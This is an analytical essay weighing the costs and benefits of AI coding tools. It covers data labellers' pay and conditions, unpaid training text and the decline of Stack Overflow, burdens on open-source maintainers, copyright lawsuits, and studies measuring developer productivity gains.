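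Yet Kourabi and Patel also report that coding is the field most in demand from labelling firms. Tests make each answer cheap to check, which lets companies train on far more tasks, and coding tools bring in enough money to pay for them. But tests don't measure everything that matters to programmers. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests but some are better designed, and it takes an experienced person to tell which.

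Synthetic data, which other models generate, can replace some of the remaining labour. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared how much improvement the same budget buys from people and from models when the task is to pick the better of two answers. It put the price of a human label at $1.30, based on an earlier project's payments to workers. A synthetic label cost 1 cent for general questions and 2 cents for summaries. For general questions, $1,000 therefore bought 769 human labels or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

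The researchers trained three small open models on each kind of data and had another model judge the answers. Synthetic data did better than human data at every budget up to $1,000. Most of its gain came from the first few hundred dollars. Spending more on it added little, and one model's win rate on general questions fell from 88% to 79%. Human data caught up only at $13,000, when it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models on general questions and for none on summaries. Mixing the two generally did worse than using the better one alone.

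This suggests that a company should buy cheap synthetic labels first and keep people for the judgements that models get wrong. But all the synthetic answers came from one small model, and a stronger one might have kept improving with a larger budget. Neither test involved code, where the scarce skill is often inventing a good task, and results from choosing between two answers are weak evidence about that skill. The labour most open to replacement is routine comparison, which programmers without rare skills can do.

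### What the workers earn

Advertised and reported pay varies enormously, even before counting differences in living costs.

| Work | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling in poorer countries | About $5 | Contrary Research |
| General tasks for Surge AI's subsidiary Data Annotation | $25 to $50 | Contrary Research |
| Engineering, legal, medical and financial tasks for Data Annotation | $75 to $150 | Contrary Research |
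| Average for Mercor's contractors, as the company reports it | $95 | Briefly |

Lawyers can earn more, up to $400 an hour according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Pay for the same kind of work can also vary widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job boards, compared advertised rates for Americans on 4 December 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the best-paying platform offered $300 an hour and the worst $24. In a typical kind of work, the highest rate was more than four times the lowest.

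Contractors' earnings depend on how many hours of work they get as well as on the hourly rate. Mercor had over 30,000 contractors when Briefly published *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI*, so the daily payments averaged about $50 each, or $250 to $350 a week. At $95 an hour, that is about three or four hours' work. Some contractors surely work full time while others go weeks without work, but for the average one this was a side income.

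The rate also leaves out unpaid time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the American union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, lists waiting for tasks, unpaid training, loss of access to work and a lack of benefits among data workers' complaints. A worker who is paid $30 an hour for 25 hours and spends another 5 unpaid hours waiting or training earns $25 an hour in practice. Because a campaign gathered these accounts, they are better evidence that the problems exist than of how common they are. The report also records that workers value the flexibility.

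凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes how suddenly the work can stop. A writer it calls Katya, who had seen AI automate much of her work in marketing, joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. They wrote questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for an unnamed client. She liked the work and thought it paid well. The project paused two days after she started, and within days a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. When Mercor offered her another job on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

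Katya's is a single case, but the structure of the business makes such cancellations likely. A few AI companies buy most of the work and can change suppliers quickly. OpenAI and Google cut back their work with Scale AI after Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025, and Meta suspended work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026. Contractors bear much of the loss when this happens, because the labelling firms owe them no notice or severance pay.

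It is for the courts to decide whether these workers are really independent contractors. *Feeding the machine* reported in December 2025 that Scale AI and Surge AI both faced lawsuits in California over unpaid wages and other complaints. Lawyers for the workers suing Surge AI accuse the company of "wage theft on a massive scale". Contrary Research's profile, updated in August 2026, still treats a win for the workers as a future possibility. Such a ruling could force Surge AI to treat its contractors as employees and pay payroll taxes and benefits, which would remove much of its cost advantage.

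### Whether a freely accepted wage settles the matter

The case for the present arrangement is that people choose to label data, so they presumably prefer it to their alternatives. A programmer who earns $50 an hour working on a rubric and could have earned $30 elsewhere is $20 an hour better off. The cost to society is also smaller than the wage. The programmer's hour was worth $30 elsewhere, so only $30 belongs in R, the value of the resources used, and the other $20 is a transfer from the AI company to the worker. On this view, the better labelling pays compared with other jobs, the more it counts as a benefit of coding tools.

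This argument is strong for an employed engineer who does a few well-paid hours in the evening, but weaker for people with few other options. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the workers. A low wage may still be the best offer available to them, in which case banning the work would make them worse off, but the terms could still be unfair and the companies might be able to afford better ones.

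For some workers, AI itself has made the alternatives worse. Katya gained by taking the job rather than being unemployed, but she may well be worse off than she was in her career before AI automated much of her work. Counting only her wage as a benefit would leave out that earlier loss.

Labelling may also harm other workers. Business Report's *How today's AI trainers could be tomorrow's displaced workers* summarises Bloomberg's concern that professionals are helping to build systems that could replace them. Each professional has good reason to accept the work, since the company will find someone else if they refuse. But if their combined work lowers pay throughout the profession, they could all be worse off, along with colleagues who never took a labelling job. The size of this effect is unknown, and cheaper software might increase demand for the people who design it.

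Consent also requires knowing the terms. A worker who accepts $45 an hour without knowing that the project may end in two days has accepted a worse deal than the advertisement suggests. Unpaid hours are a separate problem, because even a worker who freely chose the job can have a legal right to pay for all the time it takes.

Better conditions for labellers would add little to the cost of the tools. In October 2026 Mercor was taking in $3 billion a year, with two-thirds going to contractors. If they work one unpaid hour for every five paid ones, paying for those hours would cost about $400 million a year. If 30 million developers covered all of it, each would pay about $13 a year. The AI companies might respond by buying fewer hours and using more synthetic data, so some labellers would be paid for more of their hours while others lost their work.

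## Code and text taken from the web without payment

AI companies pay their data labellers, but they paid nothing for most of the code and text from which their models first learned to program. This material includes public code repositories (online folders where programmers keep their projects), software documentation, and programming question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), a lawsuit that reached the Ninth Circuit, an American appeals court, programmers allege that Copilot learned from billions of lines of code, including "all available public GitHub repositories". Stack Overflow's archive holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

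Because nobody charged for this code and text, their value doesn't appear in the companies' spending or the prices customers pay. Including them in a cost-benefit calculation requires an estimate of either what they would cost to produce or what their owners lost when the companies copied them. Those two amounts can be very different.

### What the text would cost to write again

Kandpal and Raffel base their estimate on what a company would have to pay people to write the same amount of text from scratch. They count the words and assume that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries.

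Anthropic reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text for Claude Opus 5. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 7.5 trillion words. Thirty words a minute is 1,800 an hour, so the text would cost

**7.5 trillion words ÷ 1,800 words an hour × $3.85 an hour ≈ $16 billion**

Writing the 10 trillion tokens would take about 4.2 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 2 million people. Some of the tokens came from licensed sources or other models, so the unpaid part is smaller.

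Kandpal and Raffel applied this method to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They compared the result with the cost of training each model, which covers the wear on the chips, the electricity and, for some models, the researchers' salaries. In every case, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. These ratios are hard to interpret because they rise when a company finds a cheaper way to train, even if it copies no more text.

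The wage and writing speed are deliberately low. The method prices the 40-million-word *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing, or 80 cents a word. At that rate, the training text for Claude Opus 5 would cost $6 trillion. The main weakness of replacement cost as a measure of value is that people replace something only if it is worth the expense, and no company would pay that much.

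A company that had to pay for text would also buy less of it. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which training on the same text four times did little harm to a model's quality. A company that bought a quarter of the words and used them four times would pay about $4 billion. It could also use more text that authors have placed in the public domain or allowed anyone to reuse. Researchers have already assembled such collections, with hundreds of billions to trillions of words.

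The owner's loss has little to do with any of these amounts, since the text already existed. The method values a programmer's 2,000-word blog post at $4. If the programmer wrote it for pleasure, training a model on it may cost them nothing. If the post used to bring in clients who now ask a chatbot instead, the loss could be thousands of dollars.

Kandpal and Raffel illustrate the main argument against payment with an engineer who reads a blog post about the Rust programming language, makes their employer's software faster and gets a promotion. Nobody thinks the engineer owes the blogger a share of the raise. By the same argument, a model's maker owes nothing, because the model also learns from what it reads and produces something new. The comparison is fair as far as learning goes, but a model, unlike the engineer, can answer the same question for millions of people who then never visit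 the blog. The case for payment is therefore strongest where the tools replace the sources they learned from or make those sources more expensive to run.

### Fewer questions and answers

Programmers now post far fewer questions on Stack Overflow. PPC Land's counts come from the site's public database:

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
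| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

*Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the number of questions posted on Stack Overflow each month fell from 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 969 in September 2026. The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete older ones, so the true decline is probably steeper.

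AI didn't cause all of the decline in questions on Stack Overflow. They were already falling by about 8% a year between 2016 and 2022, and PPC Land notes that newcomers had long complained of hostile moderation. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) separates the effect of ChatGPT from such trends by comparing weekly posts on Stack Overflow with those on four similar sites. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI doesn't officially offer ChatGPT. The other two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT then did badly. If posts fell by 30% on Stack Overflow and by 7% on the other sites, for example, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would be a fall of about 25%.

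That was the estimate for six months after ChatGPT's release. It assumes that activity on the five sites would otherwise have moved together, as it had during 2022. It is probably too low, since some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT despite restrictions on access. New and expert users reduced their posting by similar amounts, and readers' votes on the remaining posts hardly changed, so ChatGPT wasn't just replacing bad questions.

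Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied which questions disappeared in the three years after ChatGPT appeared. They had an AI model grade 54,600 questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The researchers conclude that easy knowledge erodes first and harder knowledge persists. However, the number of questions fell sharply at both levels. If these shares hold for the whole site, programmers posted roughly 16,000 advanced questions a month when ChatGPT appeared and about 2,000 a month at the end of 2025.

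Experts may be leaving online communities too. *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which Kenny Ching followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew faster. But on a smaller site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, experts left before the AI tools arrived. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that users with the highest reputations supplied 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and 10.9% in 2022. Questions on the site fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours.

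Not every forum shrank. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares Reddit communities whose questions a model could answer with other communities, and its estimate rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in the first six months. That result covers many subjects besides programming, but it suggests that ChatGPT didn't cause a general decline in question forums.

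A programmer who gets a good answer from a model in ten seconds is better off than one who waits hours for a stranger. Later readers lose out, because the exchange stays in a private chat. The AI company can still learn from it, but competitors and programmers who don't pay for a tool can't. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes Stack Overflow's head of community as saying that the knowledge hasn't disappeared and that people have changed how they reach it. This is true of the archive, but less true of software released since 2023, about which people have posted relatively few questions.

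If the earlier 8% annual decline had continued, programmers would have asked about 1,045,000 questions in 2025, or 936,000 more than they did. Suppose that each missing question and its answers would have saved later readers one hour in total, beyond what the models save them. At $62.50 an hour, the rate for a developer on $125,000 a year, the loss would be about $58 million a year. The one hour is a guess, and ten hours would raise the loss to $585 million.

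### Crawlers and unwanted contributions

Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, use the bandwidth of the sites they copy. Internet traffic grew by 19% in 2025 while traffic from AI bots and crawlers almost quadrupled, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Web Traffic, AI Bots and Open Data* (2026). If a fifth of a site's requests came from bots and those requests quadrupled, the site would have to handle 60% more requests without gaining any readers. PPC Land reports that Wikipedia's human traffic fell by 8% in a year, but its total visits rose because of crawlers.

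Open-source projects have small budgets for handling crawler traffic. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* describes unexpected bandwidth bills and the staff time needed to block bots. Some of the traffic comes from tools fetching a page for a user, such as a coding agent looking up documentation. That traffic will grow as the tools are used more, unlike a company's one-time crawl to train a model.

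The maintainers who decide which changes go into an open-source project often work unpaid. They now receive pull requests from people who used an AI tool and may not understand the code they submit. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collected pull requests from 294 popular projects, forecast 2025 from the pattern of 2023 and 2024, and compared the forecast with what happened.

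| Change against the forecast for 2025 | All contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | +6.8% | +5.8% |
| Share accepted | −1.1% | −18.2% |
| Accepted pull requests (derived) | +5.7% | −13.4% |

The excess came to about 27,000 pull requests over the year. Projects accepted most types of contribution almost as often as before, so the number of accepted changes rose by nearly 6%, which is hard to reconcile with the title's claim of a flood of worthless code. The harm appears among people who contributed only once, who sent more and had less accepted. This matters because projects find their future maintainers among newcomers. There was no control group, so the forecast method counts everything unusual about 2025 as an effect of AI.

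Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled as "slop" or similar. They found 1,786 in 76 projects, with 42% in just two. Maintainers accepted 0.6% and closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours. In the most common case, they gave no reason. The count reached 342 in May 2026, up from almost none a year earlier. These counts are minimums, since other projects may mark such pull requests differently or not at all.

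Security reports can be worse, because a maintainer has to take each one seriously. Afroz and colleagues report that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026. About one report in six used to be valid. After AI-generated reports arrived, the rate fell to one in 20 or 30, so maintainers had to read roughly three to five times as many reports to find each real fault.

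If reviewing each of the 27,000 extra pull requests took half an hour, the 294 projects spent 13,500 hours on them, or about $2,900 per project at $62.50 an hour. The same burden on 10,000 projects would cost $29 million a year. This estimate is probably too high, since Afroz and colleagues chose busy projects, and it excludes the value of the changes that maintainers accepted.

### Lawsuits, settlements and licences

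American courts have not settled whether a company may train a model on public code without permission. In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers argued that Copilot violates a law against removing copyright information from protected works, because it sometimes reproduces their code almost word for word without their names or licence terms. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected this claim. The judges reasoned that Copilot creates a new work that never contained the information, rather than stripping it from an existing copy. They did not consider the programmers' argument about the training stage because the programmers had forfeited it. Two claims for breach of contract remain.

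Programmers are on both sides of the question. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, calls it a big win for programmers and objects to turning a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

Thirteen authors are asking to appeal a California judge's decision that Meta's training on their books was fair use, an exception to copyright. They point out that judges have ruled differently on the question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. The best-known payment is from Anthropic, which agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*. That is 20 times the $150 at which Kandpal and Raffel's method would value a 70,000-word novel. The settlement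 paid for the downloading of pirated copies, because the judge had already held that the training itself was fair use. Programmers who published their code openly have no similar claim.

Some website owners sell access to their content. PPC Land puts Reddit's revenue from data licensing at $36 million in a quarter. The people who wrote the posts get none of it. Stack Overflow has less to sell, because its posts carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy them if they credit the author and share the result on the same terms. Han and colleagues mention that it still signed a partnership with OpenAI in 2024, and Techzine reports that its owners' revenue grew last year. A website's owner can therefore make money from AI while the community that wrote its content shrinks.

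### What a fair price would add to a coding tool

People who disagree about what authors deserve will set the price in different ways. The table divides several possible bills among 30 million developers. It assigns the whole cost to coding, although chatbots use the same text, so most of the amounts are too high. The rewriting rows spread the bill over five years. The licensing rows scale up Reddit's $144 million a year to cover all the training text. Reddit has claimed that it supplied about a third of one major model's training data. That may well be an exaggeration, so the table also shows amounts based on a 5% share.

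| Basis for the price | Cost per year | Per developer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Losses to maintainers and forum readers, as estimated above | $87 million | $3 |
| Licences at Reddit's rate, if Reddit supplies a third of the text | $432 million | $14 |
| Rewriting a quarter of the text | $0.8 billion | $27 |
| Licences at Reddit's rate, if Reddit supplies 5% of the text | $2.9 billion | $96 |
| Rewriting all the text | $3.2 billion | $107 |

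The row for losses leaves out crawler traffic. If five AI companies each had to pay for a separate rewrite, the last row would rise to about $535, or 0.4% of a $125,000 salary. Kandpal and Raffel also suggest royalties, which would spare a small company a large upfront payment. A 10% royalty on a $200 monthly plan would be $240 a year.

None of these prices would change an employer's decision to buy a tool that saves even a few hours a year. They matter more to the sellers. Anthropic's sales are running at $68 billion a year, so it could pay $16 billion over five years, but a new competitor couldn't. Requiring sellers to pay the full replacement cost might therefore protect the largest companies from competition.

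Most of the money would just move from AI companies and their customers to authors, but making the payments could be expensive relative to their size. At Reddit's rate, with Reddit supplying a third of the text, a 2,000-word blog post would earn about 12 cents a year, less than it would cost to find its author. A fund for open-source projects and question-and-answer sites would avoid this problem, though it would leave out many of the people who wrote the text. At $14 per developer, it would raise about 15 times the estimated cost of the maintainers' extra reviewing.

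## How much more developers produce with AI tools

The electricity, labelling and unpaid text behind a coding tool cost little compared with a developer's pay when spread over many users. Whether the tool is worth having therefore depends mostly on V, the value of the extra software. Researchers have measured the gain in time per task, code changes, finished releases, customer use and national output. The measures at the start of this list are the easiest to take but the least informative about value. In *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, Shore (2026) defines software productivity as value produced divided by money spent, and warns that going faster doesn't mean going in the right direction.

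### Time per task

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial in early 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

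The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%. Before starting, they had expected a cut of 24%. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

The measured slowdown is now out of date, because the models tested are several generations old. The sample was also small, and the setting was unfavourable to the tools: the programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. The gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured is still a reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of how much time they save.

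METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR doesn't trust the estimates. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants who answered a survey said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

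Researchers can miss most of the time AI saves if programmers keep the tasks it speeds up most out of a trial. For example, if AI shortens seven of a programmer's ten two-hour tasks by 5% and the other three by 60%, total time falls from 20 hours to 15.7, or by 21.5%. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%. Time savings are also hard to measure when programmers run several agents at once, because they have trouble saying how long any one task took.

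METR therefore regards the later figures as a probable lower bound. It thinks AI was likely speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, estimates a 6% speed-up across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which supports the idea that the gain varies by task. The reanalysis can't include tasks that the programmers didn't submit.

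Surveys can include people who refuse to work without AI, but they depend on self-assessment. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, about their gains from AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes minor tasks quick enough to be worth doing. A researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days has worked much faster, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

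Even the lower figures may be inflated. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on the tools. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could see public results of the work for two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

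METR's newest experiment avoids the refusals by letting everyone use AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each had eight working hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task and compared two models rather than AI with no AI. It does show that results from early 2025 are a poor guide to the tools now on sale, at least for work with a score that an agent can keep improving.

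Evidence from inside an AI company points the same way. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises an 11-week METR study, which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times for the estimate, depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Progress in models also depends on much besides programming, so the estimate doesn't measure how fast Anthropic's engineers write software.

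Older experiments show that the gains depend on the setting. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies from 2022 to 2025 that measured task time, code changes or lines of code. It found an overall gain of 0.33 in Hedges' *g*, the difference between the group averages divided by the spread within the groups. With a gain of that size, the average programmer with AI does better than about 63% of programmers without it.

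| Setting | Hedges' *g* | Distinguishable from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.73 | Yes |
| Companies | 0.19 | No |
| Open-source projects | 0.01 | No |

Laboratory tasks are short and self-contained, whereas programmers at work deal with old code, colleagues and quality checks. But only three of the 14 studies took place in companies, so the company figure is too imprecise to rule out a useful gain. Most of the studies also tested tools that predate today's agents.

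### Code changes

Researchers can count code changes over months of ordinary work without barring anyone from using AI, but a trivial pull request counts the same as a large one.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and did not limit how many tokens developers used. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

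To estimate how much AI tools raised output, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using the tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. For example, if an adopter's pull requests rose by 30% while those colleagues' rose by 10%, the estimated effect would be 1.3 ÷ 1.1, or an increase of about 18%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. By April 2026, it was an estimated 1.46 times what it would have been without AI.

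The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 and reached everyone at once. AI could have caused this too, since the whole company got better models and automatic reviewers, but this method can't separate their effect from that of other changes. He and colleagues therefore place AI's effect between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. Two stricter methods give increases of only 14% and 18%, and the second isn't statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

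People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, though this is a coarse check on quality. None of this shows that the extra code was useful, and AI models may write more lines than a person would for the same job.

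The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. Part of that gap is probably because productive people use the tools more. Gains were about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. This difference is consistent with METR's first trial, in which programmers worked on large, mature projects.

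By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month on Claude Code tokens for each developer who submitted pull requests, or about $10,300 a year. That is 8% of a $125,000 salary, so the tools would pay for themselves if even a fifth of a 46% gain were useful work. However, the company is close to a best case, with many new repositories, unlimited tokens and managers who wanted the experiment to succeed.

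A much larger study at Microsoft found a smaller effect. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to April 2026, when many of them first got Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI. Engineers who adopted either agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted through all four months. The engineers already had other versions of Copilot, so the 24% is what the agents added to those older tools.

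Engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and those who already submitted the most pull requests were more likely to try them and keep using them. The researchers estimate what adopters would have done without the agents, but a busy project could prompt someone both to try an agent and to submit more code. The researchers work for a company that sells one of the two tools. They acknowledge that a merged pull request isn't the same as the value it delivers.

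More code also means more work for the people who check it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company kept up mainly by handing review to software. Automatic reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%, while the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. It is unclear whether this works elsewhere. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up with the volume and pace than those who didn't.

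### Finished releases

A release is a numbered version of a program packaged for other people to use, so it is closer to what a customer pays for than a code change is. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from the lines they wrote to the releases they published. They matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many developers in the same year would have been using AI without leaving a public trace.

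The researchers distinguish tools that complete code as the programmer types, agents that the programmer supervises, and agents that work alone and submit a finished pull request. The table gives output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools. A commit is a saved batch of changes.

| Stage | Code completion only | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
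| Lines of code | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Developers who used every kind of tool wrote 17 times as many lines and made 180% more commits, but published only 30% more releases.

To test whether people adopt new tools when they are about to be busy, the researchers ran the same comparison for two products without AI. Commits showed no lasting rise among GitHub Pro subscribers, but rose 23% among people who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software. Since Docker may itself help programmers, 23% is a rough ceiling on how much this bias could add. That is much smaller than the 109% rise in commits for supervised agents, but about as large as the agents' 20% effect on releases.

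The percentages also give small contributors a lot of weight. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter 62% more. The 180% figure therefore overstates the growth in total code. Because releases were rare, the researchers could include only the minority of developers who had published one shortly before adopting a tool. The data cover public projects and people who adopted agents during 2025, so they exclude commercial software and this year's models.

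### Why speeding up one stage moves the whole so little

Suppose a new feature takes a developer 40 hours: 8 to decide what to build, 12 to write the code, 8 to have it reviewed and revised, 7 to test it and 5 to release it. If AI makes writing the code four times as fast, that step takes 3 hours instead of 12. The other steps still take 28 hours, so the feature takes 31 hours and the developer finishes 29% more features in the same time.

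| What changes | Hours per feature | Extra features in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 0% |
| Writing is four times as fast | 31 | 29% |
| Writing takes no time at all | 28 | 43% |
| Writing is four times as fast, but review takes 3 hours longer | 34 | 18% |
| Writing is four times as fast, review and testing twice as fast | 23.5 | 70% |

If a stage takes up a share *s* of the time, removing it completely can raise output by no more than a fixed amount:

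**largest possible output = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times the old output**

Writing code takes 30% of the time in the example, so output can rise to at most 1.43 times its original level (1 ÷ 0.7). A programmer who spends 80% of the day writing code could produce up to five times as much. This helps explain why a person building a small program alone may gain far more than an engineer at a bank.

The example assumes that the developer can spend the saved hours on the other stages. The gain can be smaller in a team where different people do the reviewing. Say the developers write 20 pull requests a week and the reviewers can check 25. If AI doubles the developers' output to 40, the team can still merge only 25, a gain of 25%, and the review queue grows by 15 every week. To merge more, the firm has to move developers into reviewing, check the code less carefully or let software check it.

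Demirer and colleagues describe this with a formula in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human work. They chose its two constants to fit the results for code completion. If people's work at a stage stays the same and the output reaching it grows *A* times, the output of that stage grows by

**(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) times**

Code completion multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Substituting 3.28 for *A* gives 1.54 times as many files, and substituting 1.54 gives 1.30 times as many commits. Repeating the step gives 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for projects and 1.09 for releases, close to the measured values. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%, because 0.25^(−1/3) is 1.59.

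The researchers call the formula highly stylised, and it underestimates what agents achieve because they also help at later stages. Agents that work alone raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, because they can prepare the whole pull request. As tools take over more testing and reviewing, the share of work that limits total output will shrink, and the gain in releases could grow quickly. In the 40-hour example, halving review and testing time raises output more than eliminating the last three hours of writing code. Deciding what to build may remain the slowest part.

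### Use by customers

A release adds little to V if nobody uses it. Demirer and colleagues counted the new apps in several app stores each month and totalled the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months.

| Store | New apps a month before the rise | New apps a month in spring 2026 | Total early use of new apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 | Roughly flat |
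| Google Play | About 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 | Roughly flat |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 | Falling, as before |

The number of new programs on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, changed little. Most of the extra apps have few or no users. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

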